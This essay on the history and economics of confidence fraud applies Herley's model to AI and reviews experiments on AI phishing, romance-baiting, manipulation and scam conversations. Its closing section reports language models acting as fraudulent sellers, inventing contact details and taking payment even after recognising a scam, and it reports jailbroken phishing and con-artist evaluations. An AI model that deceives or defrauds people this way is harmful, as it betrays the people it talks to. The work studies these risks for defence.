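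The law responded more slowly to telephone fraud than it had to mail fraud. Congress made fraud by wire a federal crime in 1952, about 75 years after the telephone was invented, and raised the penalties for telemarketing fraud in 1994. Retirees who volunteered for the FBI then secretly recorded swindlers' calls, which led to more than 400 arrests. The United States still had no national "Do Not Call" list when Shover and Coffey finished their report in 2002. One opened the following year, although criminals could ignore it.

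Nobody had good data on whether any of this worked, but the interviews suggest that the threat of prison did little to deter fraud. When asked the worst that could happen if he lied to a customer, one man said he might have to send back a cheque, or "maybe" go to prison for a year or less. Most of the 47 interviewees did not think of themselves as criminals. Shover, Coffey and Hobbs (2003), in *Crime on the Line*, add that the interviewees' workplaces looked more permanent and conventional than the gangs of earlier professional thieves, which probably made it easier for them to believe they were not criminals.

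### From the Barcelona prison to the Nigerian bank

The prisoner's story came back in the 1980s, after Nigeria's oil boom collapsed. In the new version, an official, a widow or a banker had millions to move out of a corrupt country and would share them with a foreigner who helped with the expenses. According to Brunton's *A Brief History of the Internet's Favorite Scam*, the senders used counterfeit postage to keep their costs down and forged letterheads to make the letters more convincing. In 1998 American postal officials seized 2.3 million of these letters at New York's JFK airport over three months, a scale of fraud that people now tend to associate with email.

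Faxes and then email carried the same text. Writers in Nigerian internet cafés paid about 70 cents an hour, or $2 for a whole night, and worked from shared templates that they updated from the news. Email users had known about unwanted mass messages since 1978, when a computer company advertised its new machines to users of Arpanet, the network that grew into the internet. One recipient announced that appropriate action would prevent it from happening again, but the defence that eventually helped was the spam filter. The Appendix credits the Nigerian letters with encouraging its development.

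The young men in the cafés only looked for people who would reply. They passed anyone who did to a smaller group of bosses, often lawyers, accountants or engineers by training, who could pay for stolen stationery and stage a convincing meeting abroad. "I am just a struggle-man," one writer told the anthropologist Daniel Jordan Smith, whom Brunton quotes. The sums at the top could be enormous. Between 1995 and 1997 the banker Nelson Sakaguchi transferred $242 million from Brazil's Banco Noroeste to pay for a share in a fictitious airport project.

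Courts also remained reluctant to help dishonest victims. In 2000 the businessman James Adler sued the Nigerian government and others over the $5.6 million he had paid to help move stolen public funds in return for a promised 40 per cent cut. The court refused to help him because he had "dirtied his hands". New York's judges had let Charles Tompkins go on much the same reasoning in 1906, although Adler's case was civil.

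The table compares the three. Its third row is the one that bears most on AI.

| | Prisoner's letters, 1870s–1940s | Telephone boiler rooms, late 20th century | Nigerian letters and emails, from the 1980s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | Strangers in several countries, some of them from directories | Anyone on a bought list | Millions of letters, then anyone with an email address |
| Cost of a first approach | A letter written by hand, later typed | A few minutes of a caller's pay | A counterfeit stamp, then almost nothing |
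| Cost of answering a reply | More letters and forged papers | A closer's time | A boss's time, forged papers, sometimes a meeting |
| Distance from the police | Usually abroad | In the same country at first, later often abroad | Usually abroad |
| Speed of payment | Weeks | Sometimes a sale in one call | One transfer, or many over several years |

The order of events changed much less. In every medium, a swindler approached people, told a story, handed the promising marks to a better talker (or to another character played by the same person), asked for money and then asked again. The convincer, which the prisoner's letters lacked, reappears in investment fraud. Duke University's *A Typology of Business Fraud in Modern Economies*, which summarises Balleisen's second chapter, lists early "dividends" used as bait and pleas to put more money into a company that has already failed.

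Swindlers still reuse stories. Ma, Yanai and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Scam Scenarios*, sorted 102,054 American scam reports from 2024 and 2025 into eighteen basic plots. The exact number means little, because the researchers reached it by merging 99 computer-generated clusters by hand. Shared phone numbers, email addresses and websites are firmer evidence. They linked more than 30% of the reports to identifiable campaigns, the largest of which accounted for 3,809 reports and used all eighteen plots.

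In every case the money also had to reach the swindler. Ramos's chaplain needed an address where a cheque would arrive. The fraud order worked against mail-order firms because it stopped the money from reaching them.

### An old crime at a new scale?

Whitaker concluded in 2013 that modern Spanish Prisoner scams differ from the old ones only in how they deliver the message. Ashraf similarly argues in *Synthetic Trust Attacks*, an April 2026 paper on fraud with generative AI, that AI has created no new crime but has "industrialized an ancient one". The history of the stages supports this.

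The word "industrialized" is harder to defend, because fraud was already industrial when Ware described a bulk-mail business in 1866. *The industrialisation of fraud* (Collins, 2026) attributes the industrialization to the digital economy as a whole. One of its examples is iSpoof, a subscription service whose tools and training videos helped customers impersonate banks over the telephone. Losses came to more than £43 million in the UK and an estimated £100 million worldwide. iSpoof's software disguised its customers, but they still had to hold the conversations themselves.

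Ashraf also writes of a "qualitative transformation" in fraud, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the crime is an old one. The paper proposes a model of such attacks and four hypotheses to test, but applies the model to only one case. In January 2024 an employee in Hong Kong joined a video conference with what looked like the chief financial officer and several colleagues, and transferred about $25 million. By Ashraf's account, the swindlers had recorded the fake colleagues in advance. Such a recording is a forgery, like the chaplain's notepaper and the death certificate. It is a far better one, since the victim thought he recognised the faces, but it can't respond to an unexpected question.

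Fraudsters used the post and the telephone to answer replies as well as to send out pitches. Ramos answered Webb's telegram, and boiler-room agents had answers ready in their scripts. In the 1872 statute, Congress covered anyone who planned to defraud by "opening correspondence" with another person. The opposing view, that AI brings something new because mass media could send out a pitch but could not answer the reply, is therefore wrong, as stated, about the post and the telephone.

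Printing, counterfeit stamps and email cut the cost of a first approach almost to nothing, but answering each reply still took a person who could write or talk well. Such people were scarce, so swindlers used cheap labour for the first contact and saved their best people for the marks who responded. The Nigerian email's absurd story may have helped by discouraging replies from people who were unlikely to be fooled. Olivier's typewriter let him send more letters, but he put less work into each one. A language model that could keep up a thousand correspondences as patient as Ramos's, without mixing them up and sending Webb a letter meant for McGill, would be the first of these technologies to make it cheaper to continue a con as well as to start one.

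This seems the better account of what is new, but it has two limits. Labour was already very cheap in some places. A café writer cost little more than the computer he used, and today's scam compounds force some of their workers to work, so a model may save these operations less than it would save a boiler room paying American salaries. The Nigerian bosses also produced documents, staged meetings and arranged for the money to move, so a model that writes good letters replaces only part of their work.

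## Why do swindlers choose their victims, and what changes when talk costs almost nothing?

Most people who answered the Nigerian emails were never going to pay, but dealing with them still took up the swindlers' time. These people were false positives, meaning that they looked like likely victims but weren't. In the 2012 paper *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, the Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley used false positives to explain why the emails were so ridiculous. His argument also predicts what swindlers should do once a machine can hold the conversation.

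### When does a pitch pay?

Suppose a swindler can reach N people, and a share d of them would pay if he pursued them. Herley calls these people viable. They have to be more than gullible, because they also need money that the swindler can actually get away with. Each viable person brings in a net gain of G. Everyone else brings in nothing and costs C, the price of the effort he spends on them before they drop out. Herley writes tp (true positive rate) for the share of viable people he pursues and fp (false positive rate) for the share of everybody else he pursues. If he talks to everyone who answers, these are simply the shares of each group that answer his pitch. His expected profit is

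(d × tp × G − (1 − d) × fp × C) × N

so a pitch pays only if

d × tp × G > (1 − d) × fp × C.

For a swindler who pursues everybody, tp and fp both equal 1, and the condition becomes d > C / (G + C). If one person in a hundred would pay, each success must bring in more than 99 times what a failure costs.

Suppose, for illustration, that one person in 10,000 would pay and that each payer is worth $2,000. Pursuing everyone then brings in about $0.20 per person. If C, the cost of a conversation, is $20 of labour, the swindler loses nearly $20 on each person. He can make money only with a pitch that draws payers more than about 100 times as readily as non-payers. If C is $0.02, he can pursue everyone and keep about $0.18 per person. He could still profit from a pitch that drew non-payers more readily than payers, as long as the difference was less than tenfold.

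### Why a ridiculous story can beat a good one

Suppose the swindler can send one of two emails to a million people, 100 of whom would pay. The plausible email gets answers from half of the payers and 5% of everyone else. The absurd one gets answers from a fifth of the payers but only one in 2,000 of the others. These response rates are also invented.

| | Plausible email | Absurd email |
|---|---|---|
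| Payers who answer | 50 | 20 |
| Others who answer | about 50,000 | about 500 |
| Gain from payers | $100,000 | $40,000 |
| Result if a wasted conversation costs $20 | loss of $900,000 | profit of $30,000 |
| Result if a wasted conversation costs $0.02 | profit of $99,000 | profit of $40,000 |

With human labour, a plausible email finds more victims than an absurd one but loses the swindler money. Herley's answer to the question in his paper's title is that a swindler can't see who is gullible, so he sends a story that almost everyone else will laugh at, and the gullible select themselves by replying. In this example, the plausible email becomes more profitable than the absurd one once a conversation costs less than about $1.20, so the reversal doesn't require talk to be nearly free.

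Herley's evidence about real swindlers is thin. On one website that catalogued scam emails, 51% of the emails named Nigeria as the source of the money and another 34% named some other West African country. At the time, Google suggested "Nigerian Scam" to people who typed in the country's name. Swindlers who invented a fortune and a dead official could easily have named a different country. But Herley didn't ask any of them why they hadn't, and the café writers worked from shared templates, so many may have mentioned Nigeria because the template did. That would be compatible with Herley's explanation, since he assumes that swindlers find what pays mostly by trial and error. A template that attracted too many time-wasters would have dropped out of use whether or not anyone understood why.

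The model also explains why most people who could fall for a con never meet one. In one of Herley's examples, a success is worth nine times what a failure costs, and the swindler is fairly good at telling likely payers from others. If one person in ten would pay, he profits most by pursuing 82% of the payers, but if only one in a hundred would pay, he profits most by pursuing 34% of them. A tenfold drop in potential victims therefore reduces actual victims about 24-fold, because the other payers are too expensive to find.

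Small operators have to be pickier still. If conversations cost $20 each and one in a thousand succeeds, a swindler who starts with $10,000 has about a 60% chance of running out of money before he finds a victim. He also has trouble learning who is likely to fall for the scam, because he needs many examples of victims and can't afford to find them. At two cents a conversation, a thousand failures cost him $20, so he can try everybody.

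### More plausible, smaller, slower and wider

Schneier and Raghavan (2023), in *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams*, applied Herley's argument to language models a few months after ChatGPT appeared. They expected models to take over persuading people, which would make it worthwhile for scammers to use subtler pitches and reach the much larger group of people who would never believe in a Nigerian king.

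According to Axios' *AI is perfecting scam emails, making phishing hard to catch* (2025), chatbots have removed the clumsy grammar that people had learned to look for. This is weaker evidence for the prediction than it seems, because a chatbot corrects the grammar whether or not it also takes over the conversation. By Herley's reasoning, a swindler who still answers replies by hand would fix his spelling but keep his absurd story.

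Swindlers' stories had also become more ordinary before chatbots could have been the reason. Romance-baiting, which builds a friendship or romance by message before steering the mark into a fake investment, often opens with a text that seems to have gone to the wrong number. *Victim as a Service* (Spokoyny, Vogler and colleagues, 2025) dates its emergence in China to 2016. Herley's model can explain this without AI, because it depends on the cost of a conversation (C) relative to the gain from a victim (G). If a victim is worth $100,000 instead of $2,000, then even at $20 a conversation, the pitch need only be about twice as likely to attract someone who will pay as someone who won't. Forced labour also lowers C.

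Cheaper conversation should also make small thefts profitable. Suppose a swindler pitches to people who are already interested, and one in ten pays. If each failed conversation costs $20, the theft has to bring in more than $180 to cover the nine failures. At two cents each, it has to bring in only more than 18 cents. In *I Do Intend to Deliver*, Squire (2026) tested models on a small fraud in which a seller offers free patio furniture and collects a $70 delivery fee, but the furniture never arrives. Running both sides of the conversation cost about 2.5 cents per payment, though the buyers were models too.

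Courtship should get longer for the same reason. A person who spends another week chatting to a doubtful prospect can't spend that week on somebody else, but software can talk to both. Spokoyny and colleagues found that the swindlers they studied typically mentioned payment details only after about 70 messages or more. Human swindlers put in that much work for victims who may lose tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars. If the model is right, AI should bring the long courtship of a big con to thefts of a few hundred dollars. Long courtships for such small sums would be better evidence than good grammar that conversation no longer takes much human labour, because human swindlers could rarely profit from them.

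The last prediction is a wider range of victims. In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) point out that attackers used to choose between sending everyone the same thing and studying one rich target closely, so ordinary people rarely had to worry about an attack designed for them. They had a model search half a million emails from the energy company Enron, and without human help it found an executive's affair that a blackmailer could have used. Searching the emails for secrets such as passwords cost $60 to $100 with the cheapest models, compared with $1.50 for older software that found far fewer. They say some of their attacks are still too expensive to use widely, but they expect prices to keep falling. The paper is about hacking and extortion, but the same economics apply to confidence fraud.

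Herley's model shows how much protection the old limit gave. In one example, dividing the same potential victims among twenty different frauds cuts the number of actual victims 17-fold, because the potential victims of each fraud become too rare to be worth searching for. Specialised cons therefore paid poorly unless the victims were rich. In *LLMs and the economics of Evil, Inc., with Manish Goregaokar*, a 2026 episode of the podcast Complex Systems, the software engineer Goregaokar describes a con aimed at programmers that involves a convincing company, several rounds of job interviews and a fake login page. Within days of Goregaokar's article on the subject, a version reached at least five people who work with the programming language Rust. As Goregaokar says, this con doesn't require AI, but running it by hand is very expensive.

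### What a click was worth in 2024

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) estimates the cost of the first approach. Phishing emails try to get people to click a link that leads to a theft, and spear phishing tailors the email to the recipient. The researchers sent phishing emails to 101 volunteers, who had agreed only to receive targeted marketing. The AI-written emails got 54% of recipients to click, the same as emails by human experts. The researchers budgeted half an hour of work for each expert's email, and one minute and five cents for each AI email, with four cents going to the model and one to the internet domain it was sent from.

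The researchers assumed that a successful theft brought in $136 and that 2.35% of clicks led to one, a rate they borrowed from legitimate online marketing. On those assumptions, an American who wrote expert emails by hand would be about $31 an hour worse off than in an ordinary job, while one who used the AI would be about $66 an hour better off. AI raised profits by up to 50 times in the most favourable cases. Building the system cost an estimated $16,120, so at Russian wages a phisher would have to target about 10,000 people to break even.

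The cost of writing has fallen since then. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) reports a cost of $0.002 to $0.004 per email, although the earlier figure of four cents also included researching the recipient.

The bigger problem with the 2024 estimate is that it leaves out the time it takes to turn a click into money, as Heiding and colleagues acknowledge. The cost of that time makes up most of Herley's C. By their figures, a click is worth 2.35% of $136, or about $3.20. If following up on a click costs more than that, there is no profit, however cheap the email was. At American wages, $3.20 pays for less than six minutes of a person's work. The 2024 results therefore show that AI had made the first approach cheap, which bulk email had already done for cruder pitches. Squire's experiment is more relevant to Herley's argument because it gives a cost for the conversation that follows.

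### Is talk really the bottleneck?

A model lowers C only where it costs less than the people it replaces. Fred Heiding has commented online that hiring a worker in the Philippines for about $2 an hour would still be more profitable for telephone phishing than using AI voice models, though he expected this to change. Insiders have also reported that coerced labour was still cheaper than AI.

Long conversations also cost more than two cents. Spokoyny and colleagues built a system of fake victims that kept swindlers talking for up to 46 days. Its costs are a useful guide because it did much the same work as a swindler's chatbot would, with small talk, invented biographies and selfies. At its busiest, the model cost about $2 a day. Even if it had cost that much throughout the seven-week trial, the total would be only about 17 cents for each of the 568 swindlers it talked to. That would still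 use up most of the $0.20 a head in the worked example, and it excludes the cost of the people who checked the messages.

The swindlers in that trial still behaved as if their time was valuable. Most conversations included questions that tested whether the target was real, and in a fifth of them the swindler asked for a selfie. Some swindlers used "alaye", a codeword that helps Nigerian fraudsters recognise each other and avoid wasting time on a colleague. Swindlers would have less reason to screen people this early if software did most of the talking.

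Herley's formula leaves out the cost of sending messages. Heiding and colleagues allowed a cent per email for new domains, because spam filters start to block a domain after about a hundred messages. At their full five cents per email, a million emails would cost $50,000. Even with conversations at two cents, the absurd email in the table would lose about $10,000, while the plausible one would still make $49,000. The cost of sending therefore gives swindlers another reason to prefer the plausible story, but it also means that enough recipients must pay to cover it.

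The share of people who would pay won't stay fixed. If thousands of swindlers can pursue everyone, the same people will hear many more pitches, and some will become suspicious or will have already lost their money. Herley notes that competition lowers returns, and Heiding and colleagues say the large profits they calculate may last only until people and companies adapt.

The strongest objection is that swindlers still have to collect the money. Squire's experiment covered only the conversation, not the listing, the marketplace account or the movement of funds. Swindlers often use mule accounts, which are bank accounts belonging to other people, some of whom don't know what the accounts are being used for. On the podcast, host Patrick McKenzie says that banks don't catch every illegal transfer, but they make transfers harder and force criminals to expose themselves or an accomplice.

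Suppose a mule account costs $1,000 and the bank closes it after ten payments. Each theft then costs $100 to collect. A $2,000 theft easily covers that, but a $70 theft loses money even if the talk is free. The prediction of smaller thefts should therefore hold mainly where small sums are easy to collect, as with gift cards. McKenzie points out that anything that can move $500 can also move $50,000 if someone uses it a hundred times.

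### Wasting a swindler's time

Scambaiting means posing as a victim to waste a swindler's time. Amateurs have long done it for sport, and Herley proposed using it as a defence, since every fake victim is one more false positive. In one of Herley's calculations, where real victims are already rare, making them another ten times rarer reduces the number a swindler can profitably find by a factor of 3,500.

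This only works if the swindler's time costs something. In the worked example, the absurd email earns $30,000 when a conversation costs $20, so 1,500 fake victims would wipe out the profit. When a conversation costs two cents, the plausible email earns $99,000, and wiping out the profit would take almost five million fake victims. Automation also makes baiting cheaper, but a defender would have to supply millions of convincing conversations instead of 1,500.

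Baiters can also try to identify the accounts where swindlers collect money. Early baiting programs mostly kept swindlers occupied. One called Lenny played recorded clips to telephone swindlers, and Re:scam, from the online-safety organisation Netsafe, answered scam emails from fixed templates. *Send to which account?* (Siadati, Jafarian and Jafarikhah, 2025) evaluated a system that used ChatGPT to get swindlers' account details so that banks could act on them. Over five months, the system wrote to 2,638 addresses that swindlers had used. About 49% answered, and roughly 32% of those revealed details such as a mule account. A person reviewed every message before it was sent, so the trial doesn't show that the system could safely run alone.

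*The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (Satyam, Siadati and colleagues, 2026) models what happens when both sides use AI. In the simulation, a swindler doesn't know whether he is talking to a victim or a bait, so after each message he revises his estimate and decides whether to continue. He loses five points for each turn with a bait and gains 100 for a payment. He starts to make a net loss when somewhere between 55% and 60% of the people he contacts are baits. Baits collect the most account details when their share is about 45%, because above that he gives up on too many conversations before he reveals an account.

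Satyam and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold is not a forecast. Everyone in their simulation is either a bait or a potential victim, and about half of the potential victims pay the swindler. The simulation leaves out the ordinary people who chat for a while and never pay, who make up almost everyone in Herley's model.

They also conclude that the arms race favours defenders if both sides improve at the same pace. Their numbers don't establish this, because the baits are ahead on the path they call equal-pace. On a scale from 0 to 1, the baits' skill at imitating victims is 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 when the swindler's skill at spotting baits is only 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5. When only the swindler improves, the share of baits that obtain account details falls from 23% to 2%.

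Their results on cost are more useful. When they made each turn eight times cheaper for the swindler, conversations grew from about 10 turns to 13, as Herley's reasoning would predict, and his average profit per conversation rose from 29 points to 40. But longer conversations also gave the baits more time to get account details, so he lost all 50 of his mule accounts after 543 conversations instead of 758. Multiplying average profit by the number of conversations gives almost the same total in both cases. The simulation gives the defenders 1,000 email identities and never replaces a lost mule account, so it more or less guarantees that the accounts run out first. Within those limits, it shows how cheaper conversation can fail to make a swindler richer when he is short of accounts to receive the money.

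Reaching more people helped the swindler far more. When Satyam and colleagues spread the same number of baits over eight times as many contacts, he got through almost four times as many conversations before his accounts ran out and earned nearly twice as much from each. His total profit was therefore about seven times as large.

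## Which parts of a confidence game can AI systems already play?

Cheap automated conversation helps a swindler only if the software talks well enough to get somebody to pay. Nobody has tested this by running a whole con on unsuspecting people, but researchers have tested single stages. Their experiments roughly follow Maurer's order: find the mark, win his trust, tell him the tale, take the money. The evidence is much better for some stages than for others. The main experiment on trust had real participants who didn't know that one of their new acquaintances was software, while the most detailed experiment on taking money had no human participants.

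### Finding the mark

A roper on an ocean liner had to identify a rich passenger and then learn enough about him to start a conversation. Most experiments cover only the second task, testing whether a model can look up a stranger and write an email that gets them to click a link.

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) reports a field trial on a university's 7,741 employees. Starting with only email addresses, the software searched the web for each one, condensed the first five results into a profile, and wrote a phishing email based on it. About 52% of the staff had public information linked to their address. Of the 3,310 people assigned one of these emails, 10.0% clicked the link, compared with about 4% of those who received a generic phishing email.

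That comparison overstates the AI's advantage a little, because everyone who got a personalised email had some public profile, whereas most people who got a generic one had none. The researchers also sent generic emails to about 600 people with public profiles, and between 3.3% and 7.6% of them clicked, depending on the group. Personalising the emails therefore probably came closer to doubling the clicks than tripling them. The staff knew that a phishing exercise was coming, which should have made them more careful, but the university had also set its spam filter to let the emails through.

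A senior researcher also wrote emails by hand to 100 of the staff, spending five minutes reading about each person and two minutes writing. 24.2% of the recipients clicked, clearly more than with the AI's emails. But the researcher had to work for almost half an hour per click, while the AI's emails cost three cents each, or about 30 cents per click.

This result seems to contradict the 2024 trial by Heiding and colleagues, in which AI emails and human experts' emails did equally well. The difference is probably that Heiding's experts wrote one email for their whole group of about 25 people, while the AI tailored an email to each recipient. Czybik's researcher also tailored the emails, and they did better than the AI's. Czybik's team used open models small enough to run on their own hardware, and stronger models might narrow the gap.

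More information about a person did not always make a personalised email more effective. In Czybik's trial, the people with the richest public profiles clicked on personalised emails only about half as often as the others. The researchers found that when the models had a lot of material, they paraphrased it and strayed from it, so the emails contained fewer recognisable facts. These people may also have been warier, although they weren't significantly less likely to click on generic emails.

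In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) studied which details make phishing emails more persuasive. They had a model write phishing emails for 180 American workers, using facts the workers had supplied about their own jobs. The simplest emails mentioned only the workplace, and the most detailed ones also named a colleague and a shared project. The odds that a worker would choose to open the link rose by 28% with each of the three added layers of detail, roughly doubling from the simplest emails to the most detailed. Details that were wrong, vague or unsuited to email made people suspicious. All of the workers knew the phishing was fake, so the survey shows what seems plausible to people rather than what they would do with a real email.

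Models often get details wrong because they invent them. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* found that about ten public Instagram posts were enough to write a personalised email. But a typical email used only one or two facts about the recipient, and the model made up most of the other names and places. The researchers did not send these emails. Heiding's system was more accurate. It produced useful and correct profiles for 88% of participants and wrong ones for 4%, but those participants had told the researchers where they studied or worked and in what field.

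A smaller trial, reported in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025), sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers in California. Twelve volunteers clicked, which is 11% of the people and 4.5% of the emails. The trial had no comparison group, so it can't show whether AI made any difference or whether older people are easier to fool. Carrier Management (2025) adds that four of the nine different emails drew no clicks.

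A swindler also can't tell much from a click about whether someone is worth the time. A chatbot could find out who has money by asking questions. In *Power of Words* (2025), a chatbot using manipulative conversational strategies got people to reveal some personal information in 97.3% of conversations, compared with 54.8% for a chatbot without them. Some people revealed details of the kind used to verify identity. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025) reached the conclusion in its title after randomly assigning 502 people to twelve versions of a chatbot. These experiments show that chatbots can collect the answers a roper needs, but not that they can use those answers to pick out the people who will pay, the step that matters most in Herley's model.

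### Winning trust

The best evidence on trust comes from *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025), which imitated the middle of a romance-baiting scam. The researchers recruited volunteers for a study of how people form relationships online and told them they would chat with two partners for a week. One partner was a person and the other was an AI agent posing as one. Participants chatted with each partner for at least fifteen minutes a day, using only text messages on WhatsApp. Both partners followed a plan based on swindlers' manuals but kept the friendship platonic.

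The human partners were university staff with six hours of training. The AI agent ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which newer models have since replaced. It imitated some of the habits of a person texting: it took minutes to reply, made small typing mistakes, went offline at night, and sometimes wrote first after a long silence. It also kept summaries of earlier days so it could ask about things the participant had mentioned.

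At the end of the week, 22 people filled in questionnaires about how much they trusted each partner. They trusted the AI more, and a difference this large would appear by chance about seven times in a thousand if people trusted the two equally (p = 0.007). The difference was clearest on emotional trust and on feeling connected. It was too small to rule out chance on reliability and on a scale designed for trust online.

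Participants also sent the AI partner between 70% and 80% of their messages. One called it "a very good listener", and another said that talking to it was "almost addictive". These comments suggest that its attention was the main thing that drew them. A person gets bored or busy with other things, while software can respond to every remark. Operators in scam compounds handle dozens of conversations at once, so the AI's advantage in attention might be larger over them than it was over the human partners in the trial.

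On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app, a stand-in for the moment when a swindler sends the mark to a fake investment site. About ten participants (46%) installed the AI's app, and about four (18%) installed the human's. With numbers this small, the difference is statistically significant by a standard test only if everyone who installed the human's app also installed the AI's. The AI's app may also have appealed more to people at a university, because it was a productivity tool and the human's was a puzzle game.

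There are other reasons for caution. Ten of the 32 people who started the main study dropped out, which Gressel and colleagues put down to lack of time or interest. Those who stayed had promised to chat every day, whereas a stranger who gets a text from a wrong number can ignore it. The human partners were not swindlers. They didn't have months of practice, or a boss who might beat them for missing a quota, as many compound workers do. Above all, nobody had money at stake. Installing a free app takes some trust, but far less than sending someone your savings.

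The trial more firmly supports the narrower claim that a model can pass for a friendly person for a week with people who have no reason to expect a machine. The AI made some bad mistakes, forgetting a participant's name and introducing itself a second time, but participants accepted an apology for being forgetful. One participant asked directly whether their chat partner was using AI to answer, and believed him when he said he was typing between work projects. After the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified which one. Gressel and colleagues call this hindsight, and it also fits Levine's truth-default theory.

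### Telling the tale

Google DeepMind ran the closest test of an inside man's pitch with real people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments on public policy, health and finance with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Google drew on the same methods for its published safety results for the Gemini 3 Pro model.

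Participants in the finance experiments thought they were testing an AI investment platform. They divided an imaginary sum, $1,000 in the American version, between a steady fund and a risky one. About a third then read cards that argued for one of the funds. The rest discussed the choice with Gemini 3 Pro, which had hidden instructions to promote one fund. The instructions also required manipulative tactics, such as false promises or appeals to fear, for half of these people, and prohibited deception for the other half. Afterwards everyone divided the money again and could stake a small bonus, $1 in the United States, on their final choice.

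Both versions of the model persuaded more people to switch funds than the cards did, and more of the people who talked to it staked some of the bonus. The manipulative version outperformed the other only at strengthening a preference people already had. In the policy experiments, it used at least one manipulative tactic in 30.3% of its messages, compared with 8.8% for the other version, but it did not change more people's minds. Messages that appealed to fear or guilt tended to be associated with less persuasion. So a model that argues well for a bad investment may not need tricks that a listener could recognise.

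These experiments compared the model only with a set of cards, so they don't show that it tells a tale better than a swindler. Cards can't answer questions, and Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may have found a conversation about the details more engaging. The bonus is also an ambiguous measure, because participants staked it on a mix of funds they had chosen themselves. It may reflect their confidence in that mix rather than obedience to the model.

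The results also varied by subject. On health, the model recommended one of two food supplements. People found it repetitive and less knowledgeable, and the version without manipulative instructions strengthened their preferences less than the cards did. Results from India differed from those in Britain and the United States in nearly every comparison. A model that can persuade an American to invest in a fund may therefore be much less effective on another subject or in another country.

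In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), a person or a model tried to steer participants towards right or wrong answers on a ten-question quiz. The human persuaders earned money when they succeeded, and the quiz takers earned money for correct answers. Akbulut and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that models can persuade better than paid humans. The experiment is closer to a con than most persuasion research because some of the persuaders were lying for money, but people have less reason to resist a wrong answer about trivia than a request for their savings.

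Some tales, such as the fake family emergency, require the caller to sound like a relative. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), 22 listeners heard the openings of scam calls, some recorded by people and some generated by a commercial speech program, and did worse than chance at telling which was which. The clips lasted 10 to 15 seconds, all used American male voices, and none imitated anyone the listeners knew. The experiment shows that a synthetic voice can sound human for a few sentences, but it didn't test whether a copied voice would convince a mother that she was talking to her son.

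Squire mentions a 2024 project in which Fang, Bowman and Kang built voice agents that carried out common telephone scams from start to finish, which is evidence that software can follow the steps of such a call. Voice cloning is probably the use of AI in fraud that worries people most, but there seems to be no published trial in which an AI system phones unsuspecting people and talks with them in a cloned voice.

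### Taking the money

Squire's November 2026 study of the free-furniture fraud is the most detailed look at the last step. Ten models played the seller, and Squire did not try to bypass their safeguards. Each model held 30 conversations with each of four types of buyer. In 737 of the 1,200 conversations (61%), the buyer paid some or all of the delivery fee in advance.

Results varied widely between models, which the average does not show. In the table, a seller "took part" if it neither refused outright nor stopped selling to warn the buyer. The guarded buyer was the most suspicious of the four.

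| Model | Took part (of 120) | Buyer paid in advance | Guarded buyer paid (of 30) | Paid after the seller recognised a scam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 107 | 99 | 19 | 29 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 119 | 104 | 15 | 9 |
| GLM 5.3 | 120 | 102 | 12 | 1 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super | 120 | 92 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol Pro | 120 | 90 | 0 | not known |
| Qwen 3.8 | 120 | 89 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 120 | 78 | 0 | 65 |
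| Muse Spark | 65 | 58 | 0 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 113 | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Grok refused every time. Muse, from Meta, often broke off to warn the buyer. Opus rarely refused, but in 88 conversations it agreed that the buyer should pay nothing until the furniture arrived, which protected the buyer as well as a refusal would have. A test that counted only refusals would have rated Opus about the same as Sonnet, which took money three times as often.

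When the seller took part, three of the four buyers paid in about nine out of ten conversations, while the fourth, the guarded buyer, paid in only 21%. One of the three was supposed to be cautious and objected to paying in advance, but nearly always gave in when the seller offered to take half now and half on delivery. The guarded buyer wanted proof that the seller was a real person who could be traced. Some sellers invented a name or telephone number to meet this demand. Kimi gave the guarded buyer a made-up number in 16 conversations and got the money in all 16. The dying prisoner's forged papers served the same purpose in 1905, but a swindler had to prepare those in advance.

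In 472 conversations, the seller identified the situation as a possible scam in its private reasoning or its messages. The buyer kept the money in 339 of these, so recognition usually helped. In the other 133, the seller took the money anyway. In one case, Sonnet reasoned that the sale seemed legitimate because "I do intend to deliver", although there was no furniture. Squire concludes that such models assessed their own honesty and ignored the buyer's risk. The boiler-room salesmen whom Shover and Coffey interviewed told themselves similar things, though a model's written reasoning is weaker evidence of why it acted than a person's own account.

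The main weakness is that the same model played both seller and buyer, so a high score could mean a persuasive seller or a gullible buyer. Squire had also told each buyer what would persuade it to pay, so the payment rates mostly measure whether the seller would supply it. Model buyers can also fail in ways people wouldn't. One Muse seller warned the buyer not to send money, but the buyer dismissed the warning as a prompt injection (text planted to hijack an AI system). The seller then returned to its pitch, and the buyer paid.

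Squire's results show that most of these models will commit petty fraud when asked, and that a few will lie about who they are to complete it. The results don't show how many people would pay. Some sellers also suspected they were being tested, which may have made them look slightly safer than they are.

AI laboratories run their own con-artist tests and report the results in system cards, the documents they publish about a new model's abilities and risks. In OpenAI's MakeMePay, one model is told that it is a successful con artist and another that it has just received $100. The first tries to talk the second into paying, and the test records how often it succeeds and how much it gets. OpenAI has reported MakeMePay results in system cards including the December 2024 card for its o1 model. Google DeepMind's Money Talks measures how well a model can persuade someone to give money away.

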